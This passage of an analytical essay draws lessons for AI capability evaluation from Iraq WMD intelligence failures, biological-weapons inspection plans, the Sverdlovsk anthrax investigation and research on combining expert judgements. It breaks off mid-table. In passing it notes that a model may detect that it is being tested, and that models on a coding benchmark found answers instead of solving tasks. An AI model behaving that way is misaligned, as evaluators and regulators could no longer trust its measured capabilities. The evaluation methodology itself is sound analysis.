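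The Niger reports rested on documents that the IAEA recognised as forgeries as soon as it received copies. The papers had misspelled words, wrong official titles and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Checking that date required no nuclear expertise. American agencies had received the papers in October 2002 but didn't examine them properly for months.

Only the State Department's bureau dissented on both the tubes and the broader conclusion, although it allowed that Iraq might be making a limited effort. It also warned the other agencies that month that the Niger papers looked doubtful. The bureau worked for diplomats and wasn't the government's authority on centrifuges, but it accepted the judgement of the people who were, and it didn't use weaker evidence to support the broader conclusion once the tubes were discounted.

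The IAEA reached a similar view after its inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, concluding that the tubes were probably for rockets. In March 2003, the month the invasion began, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that there was no evidence of any other purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets. The Iraq Survey Group interviewed the rocket engineers and the surviving heads of the old nuclear programme, and also decided that rockets were the best explanation. It found no design for a centrifuge with an 81-millimetre aluminium rotor. The former head of the centrifuge programme said that nobody in Iraq could have produced one.

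These witnesses had reasons to deny a nuclear programme, and the Iraq Survey Group noted that their accounts sometimes conflicted. It also reported facts that did not fully fit those accounts. Iraq had previously used less precise tubes in its rockets, and in the last months before the war it accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to import better ones. The group attributed this to bureaucratic momentum and fear of senior officials. Its explanation is plausible, and the absence of any other sign of a centrifuge programme supports it more than the interviews do.

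The WMD Commission placed most of the blame on analysis. It accepted that the agencies had little information about Iraq after inspectors left in 1998, but said that the question about the tubes was largely technical and that its critical facts were "known or knowable". Iraq's history of deception also influenced the analysts, who treated the Iraqis' explanation of the tubes as another deception even though it was true. As with the trailers of 2003, almost nothing could then count against their theory.

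The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments, and the analysts all told it the same. But people may not recognise or admit such pressure. The Department of Energy's representative at the meetings on the estimate denied that there had been any, but also said that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission also did not examine what officials had done with the intelligence. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes its statement that it had no authority to do so. The Arms Control Association notes that administration officials had played down the dissents in public.

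The CIA's analysts eventually accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets. By March 2005, two years after the invasion, the agency still hadn't published a reassessment.

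## What expertise do weapons inspectorates require?

Inspectorates have to choose inspectors before they know what the inspectors will find. The American army's rocket analysts misjudged the aluminium tubes partly because they didn't know the particular rocket, and the first scientists to test yellow rain weren't looking for bee droppings. No permanent team could have the expertise for every such case, so inspectorates need a way to bring in the right specialist in time.

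CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) contains an unusually detailed plan for inspecting industrial sites for biological weapons work. Fourteen American scientists and managers, most of them veterans of drug and biotechnology companies, developed the plan. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and talks on a protocol that would have added inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The group also thought the draft was poor, but believed that better inspections could work.

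### The 2004 industry plan

The draft protocol would have sent four inspectors to a site for two days, with a two-hour tour. The veterans wanted teams averaging six to eight inspectors, never fewer than five, for about five days. They feared that a shorter visit would usually show that a plant could make weapons but not whether it did.

Inspectors would need a bachelor's degree in a relevant science and at least eight to ten years of work in areas such as research and development, operations management or scale-up (moving from laboratory quantities towards full production). The veterans ranked this experience above education. They planned slightly different core teams for factories and for development sites, where companies work out how to make a new product.

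| Core member | Type of site | Main job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team leader | Both | Runs the inspection and negotiates with the host |
| Facilities engineer | Both | Examines the building, above all its ventilation |
| Industrial microbiologist | Both | Assesses the organisms and the work done with them |
| Biochemical or bioprocess engineer | Factory | Assesses the production process |
| Specialist in regulation, quality control, instruments or validation | Factory | Checks that the plant's controls suit its product |
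| Quality assurance expert | Development | Examines the records |

The leader might be a former company vice-president who had worked in the laboratory, on the production line and in the front office. The microbiologist could be a bacteriologist, a virologist or an infectious disease specialist, depending on the site. One of the veterans argued that an infectious disease specialist has a differently trained "nose" and would be better at noticing odd products or experiments.

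After studying public information about a site, the team leader could add up to five specialists for a factory or seven for a development site, such as a veterinarian, toxicologist or chemist. An unexplained disease outbreak near a factory would be a reason to bring an infectious disease specialist. If the site worked with a particular organism, the team should include someone with experience handling it.

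A trial inspection in 2000 shows why the veterans insisted on this. The Public Health Research Institute in New York let two inspectors examine a laboratory that studied tuberculosis, and the organisers planted several clues suggesting weapons work. Both inspectors were former military officers with long experience of looking for biological weapons, but neither had ever worked with tuberculosis. According to CSIS, they either didn't recognise the clues or didn't understand the ones they saw. The trial shows that experience of inspecting wasn't enough, though it can't show that a tuberculosis researcher would have done better, because none took part.

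The veterans wanted every inspector to be trained in auditing and in the psychology of interviews. Different inspectors would ask an employee the same important question up to three times, casually enough that the employee wouldn't notice, and then compare the answers. A criminal psychologist would also teach inspectors to tell signs of lying from ordinary nervousness. Comparing answers gives inspectors something they can check, but the psychologist's lessons are the least convincing idea, because people generally do little better than chance when they judge honesty from demeanour.

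Trial organisers would screen candidates for technical ability and conflicts of interest. Candidates would disclose their sources of income, consulting work, links to foreign powers, any criminal record and the countries they had visited in the past ten years. Some of the veterans worried that broad rules would exclude the best people, as they thought had happened on review panels at the US Food and Drug Administration. The group still chose broad disclosure, partly because executives can forget that they sit on another company's board. The host company could also veto any member of the team.

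### Why the method needs practitioners

The veterans designed the inspection to find inconsistencies. A factory would declare only what it made and how much. Before the visit, the team would spend two days reading public records, such as patents, staff publications, environmental filings and local news, and decide what an ordinary site of that kind should look like. One veteran's example of an inconsistency was a baby food factory whose staff held patents in aerosol technology.

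On arrival, the inspectors would spend about four hours reading floor plans, equipment lists and similar documents, then tour the site. Each inspector would then separately rate 17 features, from waste handling to staff training, giving a 0 if a feature matched expectations and a 1 if it needed explaining. The leader would compare the ratings, give extra weight to members who knew the area in question, and assign people to investigate each 1 through documents, interviews and further checks. Even if everyone gave only zeros, the team would still check the products, the air handling and the equipment.

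Practical experience helps inspectors notice and interpret ambiguous evidence. Suppose a plant has much stronger containment than its declared organism requires. An inspector who has run such a plant knows how expensive that containment is and will wonder why anyone paid for it. But the inspector also knows that companies often overbuild to leave room for growth, and can check the maintenance records to see whether staff have been running the system and changing its filters. A layperson might miss the discrepancy or treat it as proof of guilt.

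On a visit to a European plant, one of the veterans found raw materials that didn't match the products. The mismatch was innocent; managers explained that the materials belonged to another product line, which wasn't running at the time. She recommended asking for records that match what an inspector sees, and comparing stocks with the number of shifts and the claimed output.

Smithson's 2011 address to the convention's members in Geneva, *Statement of Amy E. Smithson, PhD*, gives some evidence that experienced inspectors can tell legitimate sites from suspicious ones. On their first two missions to Iraq, UNSCOM's biological inspectors easily recognised a bakery, a blood bank, a dairy and a drug company as legitimate, while Al Hakam and two other sites looked suspicious. This suggests that they didn't suspect every plant with a fermenter. But Smithson was arguing for inspections, and it took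 UNSCOM years to prove its suspicions about Al Hakam.

Specialists' expectations can also mislead them, as happened to the French and Russian inspectors at Al Hakam. The veterans' idea of normal practice came largely from American companies, and they wanted only US citizens in the first trials. A team like that could mistake a poor country's improvisations for signs of a weapons programme, or overlook a programme that skipped the usual steps.

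The plan also treats perfect records as suspicious, since no real plant runs perfectly. Bad records would raise questions too, although the veterans accepted that such records usually reflect a disorganised laboratory. Inspectors who can find fault with both good and bad records risk repeating the CIA's mistake over the Iraqi trailers, when almost no evidence could count against the theory. To avoid this, they would have to decide beforehand what evidence would satisfy them.

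Even an excellent team could miss a dangerous organism carefully labelled as a harmless relative. The veterans conceded that only a laboratory test might settle such a case. They had first wanted to reserve most sampling for challenge inspections, which follow an accusation of cheating, but in 2004 they also allowed it as a last resort on routine visits.

### The proposed trials

The veterans regarded all this as a hypothesis and wanted to test it at American companies. The first trials would take place at legitimate, cooperative sites with no planted evidence, so they could reveal false alarms but not misses. In later trials, with the company's consent, organisers would plant evidence and hosts would refuse access to rooms, documents or staff.

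It would take many such trials to establish that inspectors rarely miss anything. If they find the planted evidence in all of *n* independent trials, the highest miss rate *m* that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent level satisfies

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Ten successes in ten trials would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 26 percent. Fifty successes in fifty trials would lower that limit to about 6 percent.

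No such trials seem to have taken place in the years after the plan appeared. When Smithson urged the convention's members in 2011 to reconsider inspections, she relied on UNSCOM's experience and mentioned no trial at an American company. She apparently also wrote the 2004 report, whose preface bears her initials, so she would have had good reason to cite a successful trial. Her omission doesn't prove that none took place, and it isn't evidence about the years after 2011.

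The obstacles were largely political and commercial. A 1999 American law required trials at industrial, government and academic sites, but CSIS reports that the Clinton and Bush administrations ignored it. One veteran said companies had "nothing to gain and everything to lose" by volunteering. The chemical industry had been more willing. It hosted seven trial inspections, and its trade association then argued publicly that the Chemical Weapons Convention would protect companies' secrets.

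### How the existing inspectorates find their people

The UN tried two ways of staffing weapons inspections in Iraq. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked there from 1991 to 1998, mostly borrowed staff whose governments kept paying them. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced it and inspected in 2002 and 2003, mostly hired its own staff. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* compares the two approaches.

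UNSCOM borrowed experts from governments, many of which sent their best at first but later tended to send less experienced people. The same inspectors often couldn't return for a follow-up visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about a site and its staff. UNSCOM's reliance on a few governments also created a strong impression that the United States, and to a lesser degree Britain, had influence over it.

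UNSCOM's chief inspectors had three days of training before a mission, and everyone else learned on the job. UNMOVIC, which had two years to prepare, gave all its inspectors several weeks of training in weapons technology, dual-use equipment, sampling, safety and cultural sensitivities. It kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff and set up a roster of trained specialists from more than 50 countries that it could call on at short notice.

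The roster didn't remove the shortage of experts. UNMOVIC reports that both bodies struggled to recruit fermenter experts, chemical process engineers, munitions specialists and missile engineers. People who had produced biological or chemical weapons in bulk were rarer still and came from very few states. This creates an awkward choice, because the people who know the hazards most directly often come from governments that the inspected country distrusts. UNMOVIC recommended mixing them with inspectors from other countries, who contribute different skills and may temper their colleagues' judgements. It also had trouble finding interpreters who understood the technical language.

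UNMOVIC separated field operations from analysis because UNSCOM's small staff had been too busy with inspections to study all the information it received. It planned to rotate people between the two divisions so that analysts would know the sites, but the divisions ended up competing for the same few experienced people. This is UNMOVIC's assessment of its own methods, and it spent too little time in Iraq to show whether better training led to better interpretations of evidence.

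The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are permanent bodies with more predictable work, mostly at sites that states have declared. Both must respect a state's right to refuse particular inspectors. The OPCW normally limits professional staff to seven years' service, which brings in people with recent experience but loses some of the institutional knowledge that UNMOVIC valued. According to CSIS, OPCW headquarters checks each draft inspection report against what inspectors have seen at similar plants around the world. This gives inspectors who have visited only a few plants a much broader basis for judging what is normal.

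The IAEA had to bring in weapons and enrichment specialists for its 1991 inspections in Iraq, and biological inspections would need such help more often. A chemical industry veteran who worked on the plan rated the difficulty of monitoring the nuclear treaty at 1, the chemical treaty at 10 to 100, and the biological treaty at 100 to 1,000. These ratings are only impressions, but they help explain why the plan requires so many kinds of specialist.

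### UNSCOM's scientific panels

UNSCOM also asked outsiders to check its conclusions. In April 1995, March 1998 and July 1998, its biological inspectors showed multinational panels of scientists their evidence that Iraq's declarations were incomplete and inaccurate. The panels uniformly supported the inspectors, according to Smithson, and UNSCOM then took the evidence to the Security Council.

Within three months, Iraq vindicated the first panel by admitting that it had produced biological agents. The 1998 panels are harder to assess, because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and records, which made a complete accounting impossible. A panel could therefore be right that Iraq's declaration was incomplete without knowing whether any weapons remained. The American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpile.

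The panels' unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. The inspectors prepared the case that the panels judged, and Smithson doesn't say who chose the members or whether they saw the best argument for Iraq's position. The members may have agreed because of the evidence the inspectors chose to show them.

### What could carry over to AI evaluation?

Arms inspectors and AI evaluators usually face different questions. Everyone agreed that the fermenters at Iraq's Al Hakam plant could grow bacteria, and the dispute was over what Iraq wanted them for. AI evaluators have to establish what a system can do, even when nobody doubts the developer's intentions. Inspectors' skill in exposing cover stories is therefore of limited use in judging a test score.

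It would be more useful for checking an international agreement limiting the training of AI systems. The 2004 plan has inspectors compare a plant's energy supply with its equipment and declared work. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly compare its power supply and chips with the computing its operator had declared. A mismatch might reveal undeclared training, but it wouldn't show whether the resulting system could help someone make a weapon.

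Forming expectations and pursuing inconsistencies fits AI evaluation well. For example, a reviewer who knew roughly how many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken would have asked how the best models scored so high. The inspectors' separate ratings could also help, because they record what each specialist found odd before the leader decides what to pursue.

Reviewers of AI systems have a much less settled norm to compare results with. The veterans wanted to start with factories because a manufacturing process stays the same from batch to batch, and they expected development sites to be harder. AI systems are more like development sites, since developers replace models within months and a better scaffold can greatly raise the same model's score. An expert in virology or network intrusion can have ten years of relevant practice, but nobody has spent ten years evaluating systems like today's.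 A rule requiring that much experience would therefore work for choosing experts on the hazards, but not experts on measuring AI capabilities.

Matching specialists to sites carries over more directly. A team reviewing a biological evaluation could have a permanent core of people who understand AI testing and add someone who has used the laboratory technique in question. The New York trial suggests that a general biosecurity expert might not be enough. The counterpart to the quality assurance expert is someone who reads the records of individual test runs and can notice when a model found the answers instead of solving the task.

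AI evaluators can copy a system and run it again, which gives them a large advantage over weapons inspectors. They could also test their reviewers, as the veterans hoped to test inspectors, by giving them results from systems whose abilities the organisers already knew. Fifty such tests would cost far less than fifty inspections of drug companies. The inspectors' repeated questions would be less useful with a model, because it may detect that it is being tested. Reviewers could put those questions to the developer's staff instead, for instance by asking several people separately how hard they had tried to elicit a capability.

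Iraq had to show that it had no weapons left, and UNMOVIC concluded that asking a country to prove a negative leads to "unending inspections". AI testing has the same problem, because failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability can't prove that it is absent. A regulator that asked for such proof would never know when to stop testing, so it would need to say beforehand how much testing, and by whom, would be enough.

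## How far can domain experts be trusted, and how should their judgements be combined?

A regulator deciding whether an AI system has been tested enough will want advice from people who know the hazard. But specialists sometimes badly misjudge their own field, and even a unanimous panel of them can be wrong.

### The case against domain experts

In August 2025, the nonprofit that ran the novice laboratory trial described by Hong and colleagues contacted the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, to get forecasts of the trial's results before anyone knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that FRI surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Respondents predicted what share of novices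 would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group that knew most about the laboratory work made the worst predictions, the group that knew least made the best, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. But when the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order more than 75 percent of the time.

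People become skilled at judgements when they make many of them and soon find out which were right. A virologist learns within days whether a culture has died, but rarely sees an untrained person attempt the same work alone, and almost never learns whether a warning about misuse was justified. Long practice also makes it hard to remember how difficult a task was at first, which may be why the virologists expected so much of the novices.

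In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of political predictions by 284 experts. The experts did worse than simple statistical rules and were hardly more accurate inside their specialities than outside them.

Experts in a field have also usually read the same textbooks, so they may agree because they share a mistake. They may have a stake in the answer. People who worry about biological weapons are more likely to choose biosecurity as a career, and their funding may depend on others sharing the worry. Others can also accept an expert's error because of the expert's reputation. The CIA grew more confident that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges because the Army's rocket specialists had wrongly ruled out rockets. On this view, an official who can't check an expert's reasoning should trust it no more than a careful generalist's.

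### What experts still contribute

The virologists misjudged the novices more than they misjudged the effect of AI. They expected AI to raise the novices' success rate by a third, from 30 to 40 percent, while the superforecasters expected it to double, from 8 to 16 percent. The trial found no increase, so the virologists were arguably closer on the relative increase. This comparison is rough, because dividing one group median by another doesn't give the relative increase that a typical member of the group expected.

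Forecasting a trial is also a different task from interpreting its results. A superforecaster can do well by assuming that most ambitious projects disappoint, without knowing anything about cell culture. That assumption wouldn't help anyone notice that the models in the trial had given novices the wrong DNA sequences. Generalists depend on specialists for much of their information. FRI's superforecasters could make sensible estimates partly because biologists had written about how hard such work is.

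These replies support using experts for questions about their own field, but a group of experts can still all make the same mistake, as some distinguished scientists did when they studied an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials said the victims had handled or eaten meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies came to believe that Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, had accidentally released anthrax spores into the air.

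The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later argued that yellow rain was bee droppings, to examine the evidence on the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalled that the timing made the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, seem plausible. Textbooks said that people fell ill five to seven days after exposure to anthrax, but new cases had appeared in Sverdlovsk for six weeks. People could have kept contaminated meat in refrigerators and eaten it over several weeks, whereas a passing cloud of spores would have exposed everyone at about the same time.

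In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak to speak in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. More than 200 scientists and arms control specialists attended. The physicians attributed the outbreak to contaminated bone meal in animal feed and reported 96 cases, of which 79 were intestinal, including all 64 deaths. They also showed photographs of victims' damaged intestines. Meselson's article *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published that September, called their account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, Wampler and Blanton's 2001 introduction to declassified documents on the case, reports that he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the physicians' account.

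Meselson told Statecraft that he had only reported what the Russians said and had "no great belief at the time". His article went further, suggesting that more Soviet documentation might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". But he had asked for years to visit Sverdlovsk, and he and three colleagues who attended the 1988 meetings later wrote that they had come away wanting more evidence from autopsies and the pattern of cases.

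At least one official saw a problem in the Soviet figures straight away. On 13 April 1988, two days after the Washington meeting, Einsel, an army general working as a national intelligence officer, wrote to the CIA's deputy director in a memorandum titled *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988). He noted that two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families eat together, so bad meat should have made several people in some households ill. Einsel thought the figures "far more consistent with a work-related accident". The Soviet physicians explained why so few children fell ill by saying that children ate inspected meat at school, while families saved scarce meat at home for the adult doing the heaviest work.

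### What changed the conclusion

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993) reported in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* that autopsies of all 42 victims showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax in the lymph nodes of the chest. Thirty-nine also had bleeding in the stomach or intestines, but only nine had inflamed lymph nodes around the gut. The pathologists concluded that the infection had reached the gut through the blood. So the photographs shown in 1988 could have been genuine and still misled the audience about how the victims caught the disease.

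The victims' locations pointed to a source of the anthrax. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Science, 1994) obtained an official list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their relatives, asking where each patient had spent the daytime before falling ill.

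The team could establish where 66 patients lived and worked. During the first week of April, 57 of them had spent their days in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Another three lived in the zone but worked elsewhere. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five men who lived and worked outside the zone helped date the release. They had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 that began on Monday 2 April, and they went home each evening. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the zone for most of that Monday. For the rest of April, fewer than 2 percent of the reports showed wind from that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after that Monday.

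Meselson and colleagues still had to explain why some victims fell ill weeks after a single day's exposure. Experiments on monkeys, some of them published in the 1950s, had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks and that illness can begin up to about 90 days after exposure. In Sverdlovsk the longest delay among the fatal cases was 43 days. The late cases were therefore consistent with an airborne release. They had seemed to rule one out because of the textbook figure for the delay, which came from very limited human data.

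American intelligence analysts had been right about the release, but they had made the same error as people on the other side of the dispute by relying on a short incubation period. To explain the late cases, they supposed that some people had eaten meat from animals contaminated by the cloud. The analysts also repeated reports of 1,000 or more cases, and a Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet said that an explosion had probably released up to 10 kilograms of spores. Wampler and Blanton write that, according to people involved in the Soviet programme, maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

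The amount released remains in dispute. Meselson and colleagues estimated it at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. William Patrick, the American weapons veteran who later misjudged the Iraqi trailers, said he and other experts "hooted" at this estimate. Any estimate depends on how few spores can infect the most susceptible people, which scientists had to infer from animals. A small release could have come from defensive research, but Ken Alibek, the former Soviet weapons official, said Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

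The scientists were wrong about Sverdlovsk, but they had been deliberately deceived and couldn't visit the site. People closer to the outbreak seem to have known more. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, said decades later in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he and his colleagues had recognised the meat story as "utter nonsense" from the pattern and timing of the cases. The visiting scientists corrected their mistake by obtaining other kinds of evidence, which further discussion of the 1988 slides would not have given them.

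### Experts on the progress of AI

Experts on biological risk have also misjudged AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) described what it called the largest study of expert views on whether AI could help people use biological weapons. The study surveyed 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, 27 of whom had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

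The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI system matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. The experts also thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. They put it at 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, but at 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

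Most participants expected AI to reach the VCT level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The superforecasters predicted this no better than the experts did. A biologist can know exactly what a virology question requires without knowing how fast AI systems are improving, so the experts' error came mainly from a lack of measurement knowledge.

The experts' 1.5 percent estimate was also a poor guide to what people would think once AI reached that level. FRI's later survey about the laboratory trial asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. AI had passed the VCT milestone by then, but the median answer was still 0.3 percent. The surveys had different participants and the questions weren't identical, but the later question counted more kinds of outbreak, which would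 tend to raise the estimate. A regulator that had planned to act once expert estimates of the risk rose fivefold might therefore not have acted.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others for new forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) found that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In a later round, in April and May 2026, the experts gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median date for this, if it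 arrives, as 2050, and the superforecasters' as 2047. Those dates cannot be checked yet, but the experts' apparent underestimation of benchmark progress is a reason to treat them with caution.

Raising every expert estimate of AI's danger to correct for this would make some of the estimates worse. The respondents underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but most of them overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

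### Do graders agree with each other?

In many evaluations, an AI system writes a long answer that someone has to grade. If two experts grade the same answer differently, a score near a capability threshold may depend on who did the grading.

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two graders agree, but this can look high by chance. Suppose each grader labels 5 percent of answers dangerous, entirely at random. They'll still agree on about 90 percent of answers, because both call most of them harmless. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

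κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree exactly as often as expected by chance.

In OpenAI's reviews of 286 suspect tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, agents judged 200 broken and engineers judged 249 broken. These totals don't show how often the two reviews agreed on individual tasks. If the engineers' list included all 200 of the agents' tasks, the reviews agreed on 237 of the 286, or 83 percent. If the lists overlapped as little as possible, they agreed on only 163, or 57 percent. Chance alone would produce about 65 percent agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Even the highest value would mean only moderate agreement, although this is a question about software that engineers can check by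 reading the code.

AI graders are cheap, can read every answer, and do fairly well on everyday questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But spotting a subtle error in a laboratory protocol takes more specialist knowledge than choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so the result may not hold for biology or chemistry.

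An AI grader can also make the same mistakes as the system it grades, especially if the two learned from much of the same text. If both learned the same false claim about a reagent, the grader will mark the wrong answer correct. Evaluators can check for this by having several experts grade a sample of answers separately and comparing the AI grader with each of them. The sample should include enough answers the experts consider dangerous. If it has only a few, the grader could miss them all and still agree with the experts on almost every answer.

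### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation is a way of collecting expert judgements designed to prevent a few people from dominating the group. Each expert first makes a private estimate and writes down the reasons. The group then sees all the estimates, often without names, and discusses why they differ. Finally, each expert privately revises their estimate, and an organiser combines the revised estimates. The first estimate is private because people who hear a confident colleague speak before they have formed a view may never notice their own doubts.

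FRI's resurvey on the laboratory trial resembled this. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, then answered again. On outbreak risk, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved much closer together.

This shows that the participants responded to the evidence and to each other, but not that they became more accurate. Nobody knows the true outbreak risk, and the survey can't separate the effect of the results from the effect of seeing other people's answers. The forecasters may also have relied too heavily on one trial, in which only four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1 to 13 percent, but the middle half of the forecasts for a repeat in 2026 with newer models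 fell between 6 and 7.5 percent.

An organiser can also give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method. Each expert answers "seed" questions from the field by giving a low number that they think the true answer has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high number that they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The organiser knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.

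If an expert judges uncertainty well, 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the low number, 45 percent between the low number and the middle, 45 percent between the middle and the high number, and 5 percent above it. Cooke's method measures how far the actual shares *s* depart from these expected shares *p*:

*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

For *N* seed questions, a statistical test converts 2*ND* into a calibration score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The method multiplies this by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can avoid being wrong by giving very wide ranges. Experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

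Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert's contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half the true answers lie outside that expert's ranges, and the score is about 0.014. If both give equally narrow ranges, the first expert's judgement gets about 60 times the weight of the second's, regardless of who is more famous.

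Critics doubt that success on seed questions predicts success on the question that matters. They also point out that a few surprising answers can change the weights greatly. If one more answer had fallen above the first expert's range, that expert's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that evaluators should test the method on questions not used to set the weights. When he did so, he found no clear advantage over a simple average.

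Abigail Colson and Cooke responded with a larger analysis in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights with 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and precision. Its advantage came from giving narrower ranges, and equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-out questions. That could be a bad trade for a reviewer of dangerous capabilities, because a range that is too narrow can exclude the outcome a threshold is meant to guard against. Cooke has a stake in the method, though anyone can repeat the analysis.

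The Forecasting Research Institute's laboratory survey shows the promise of performance weighting and its main difficulty, which is that the weights depend on the questions used to score people. When the researchers scored respondents on 12 questions that the trial had answered, the 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. An organiser who weighted people by these scores would largely ignore the virologists. But if the seed questions were about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters might be given less weight instead. In September 2025 the institute reported that participants in another of its projects, "especially superforecasters", had underestimated AI progress on such tests.

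Even the 15 most accurate respondents disagreed widely about the outbreak risk, with the middle half of their original estimates running from 0.01 to 0.725 percent. Knowing how novices would do in a laboratory evidently didn't settle how likely an attack or accident was. Seed questions should therefore resemble the judgement the reviewer will have to make. Virologists might get questions about laboratory errors, and AI specialists might get questions about faulty tests.

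### What a panel of five adds

Suppose reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a dangerous capability, and that each reviewer detects the capability 80 percent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is absent. With these assumed numbers, we can calculate how much a panel adds.

A positive verdict from one reviewer is 0.8/0.1, or eight times, as likely if the capability is present. The odds before the review were 1 to 9, so afterwards they are 8 to 9:

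P(present | one positive) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

Now suppose five reviewers judge the evidence independently and the panel goes with the majority. At least three of the five will say yes 94.2 percent of the time if the capability is present, but only 0.86 percent of the time if it is absent. A positive majority therefore raises the probability to

(0.1 × 0.942) / (0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.0086) ≈ 92%

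If all five reviewers always make the same mistakes, the verdicts after the first add nothing, and the probability that the system has the capability stays at 47 percent. The panel can also miss a capability. A negative majority from five independent reviewers lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, but five who always make the same mistakes lower it only to 2.4 percent, the same as a single reviewer would.

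Most real panels fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the five reviewers sometimes all give the same verdict for a shared reason, such as a wrong figure in a textbook, and otherwise judge independently.

| Chance that all five share one judgement | Probability after a positive majority |
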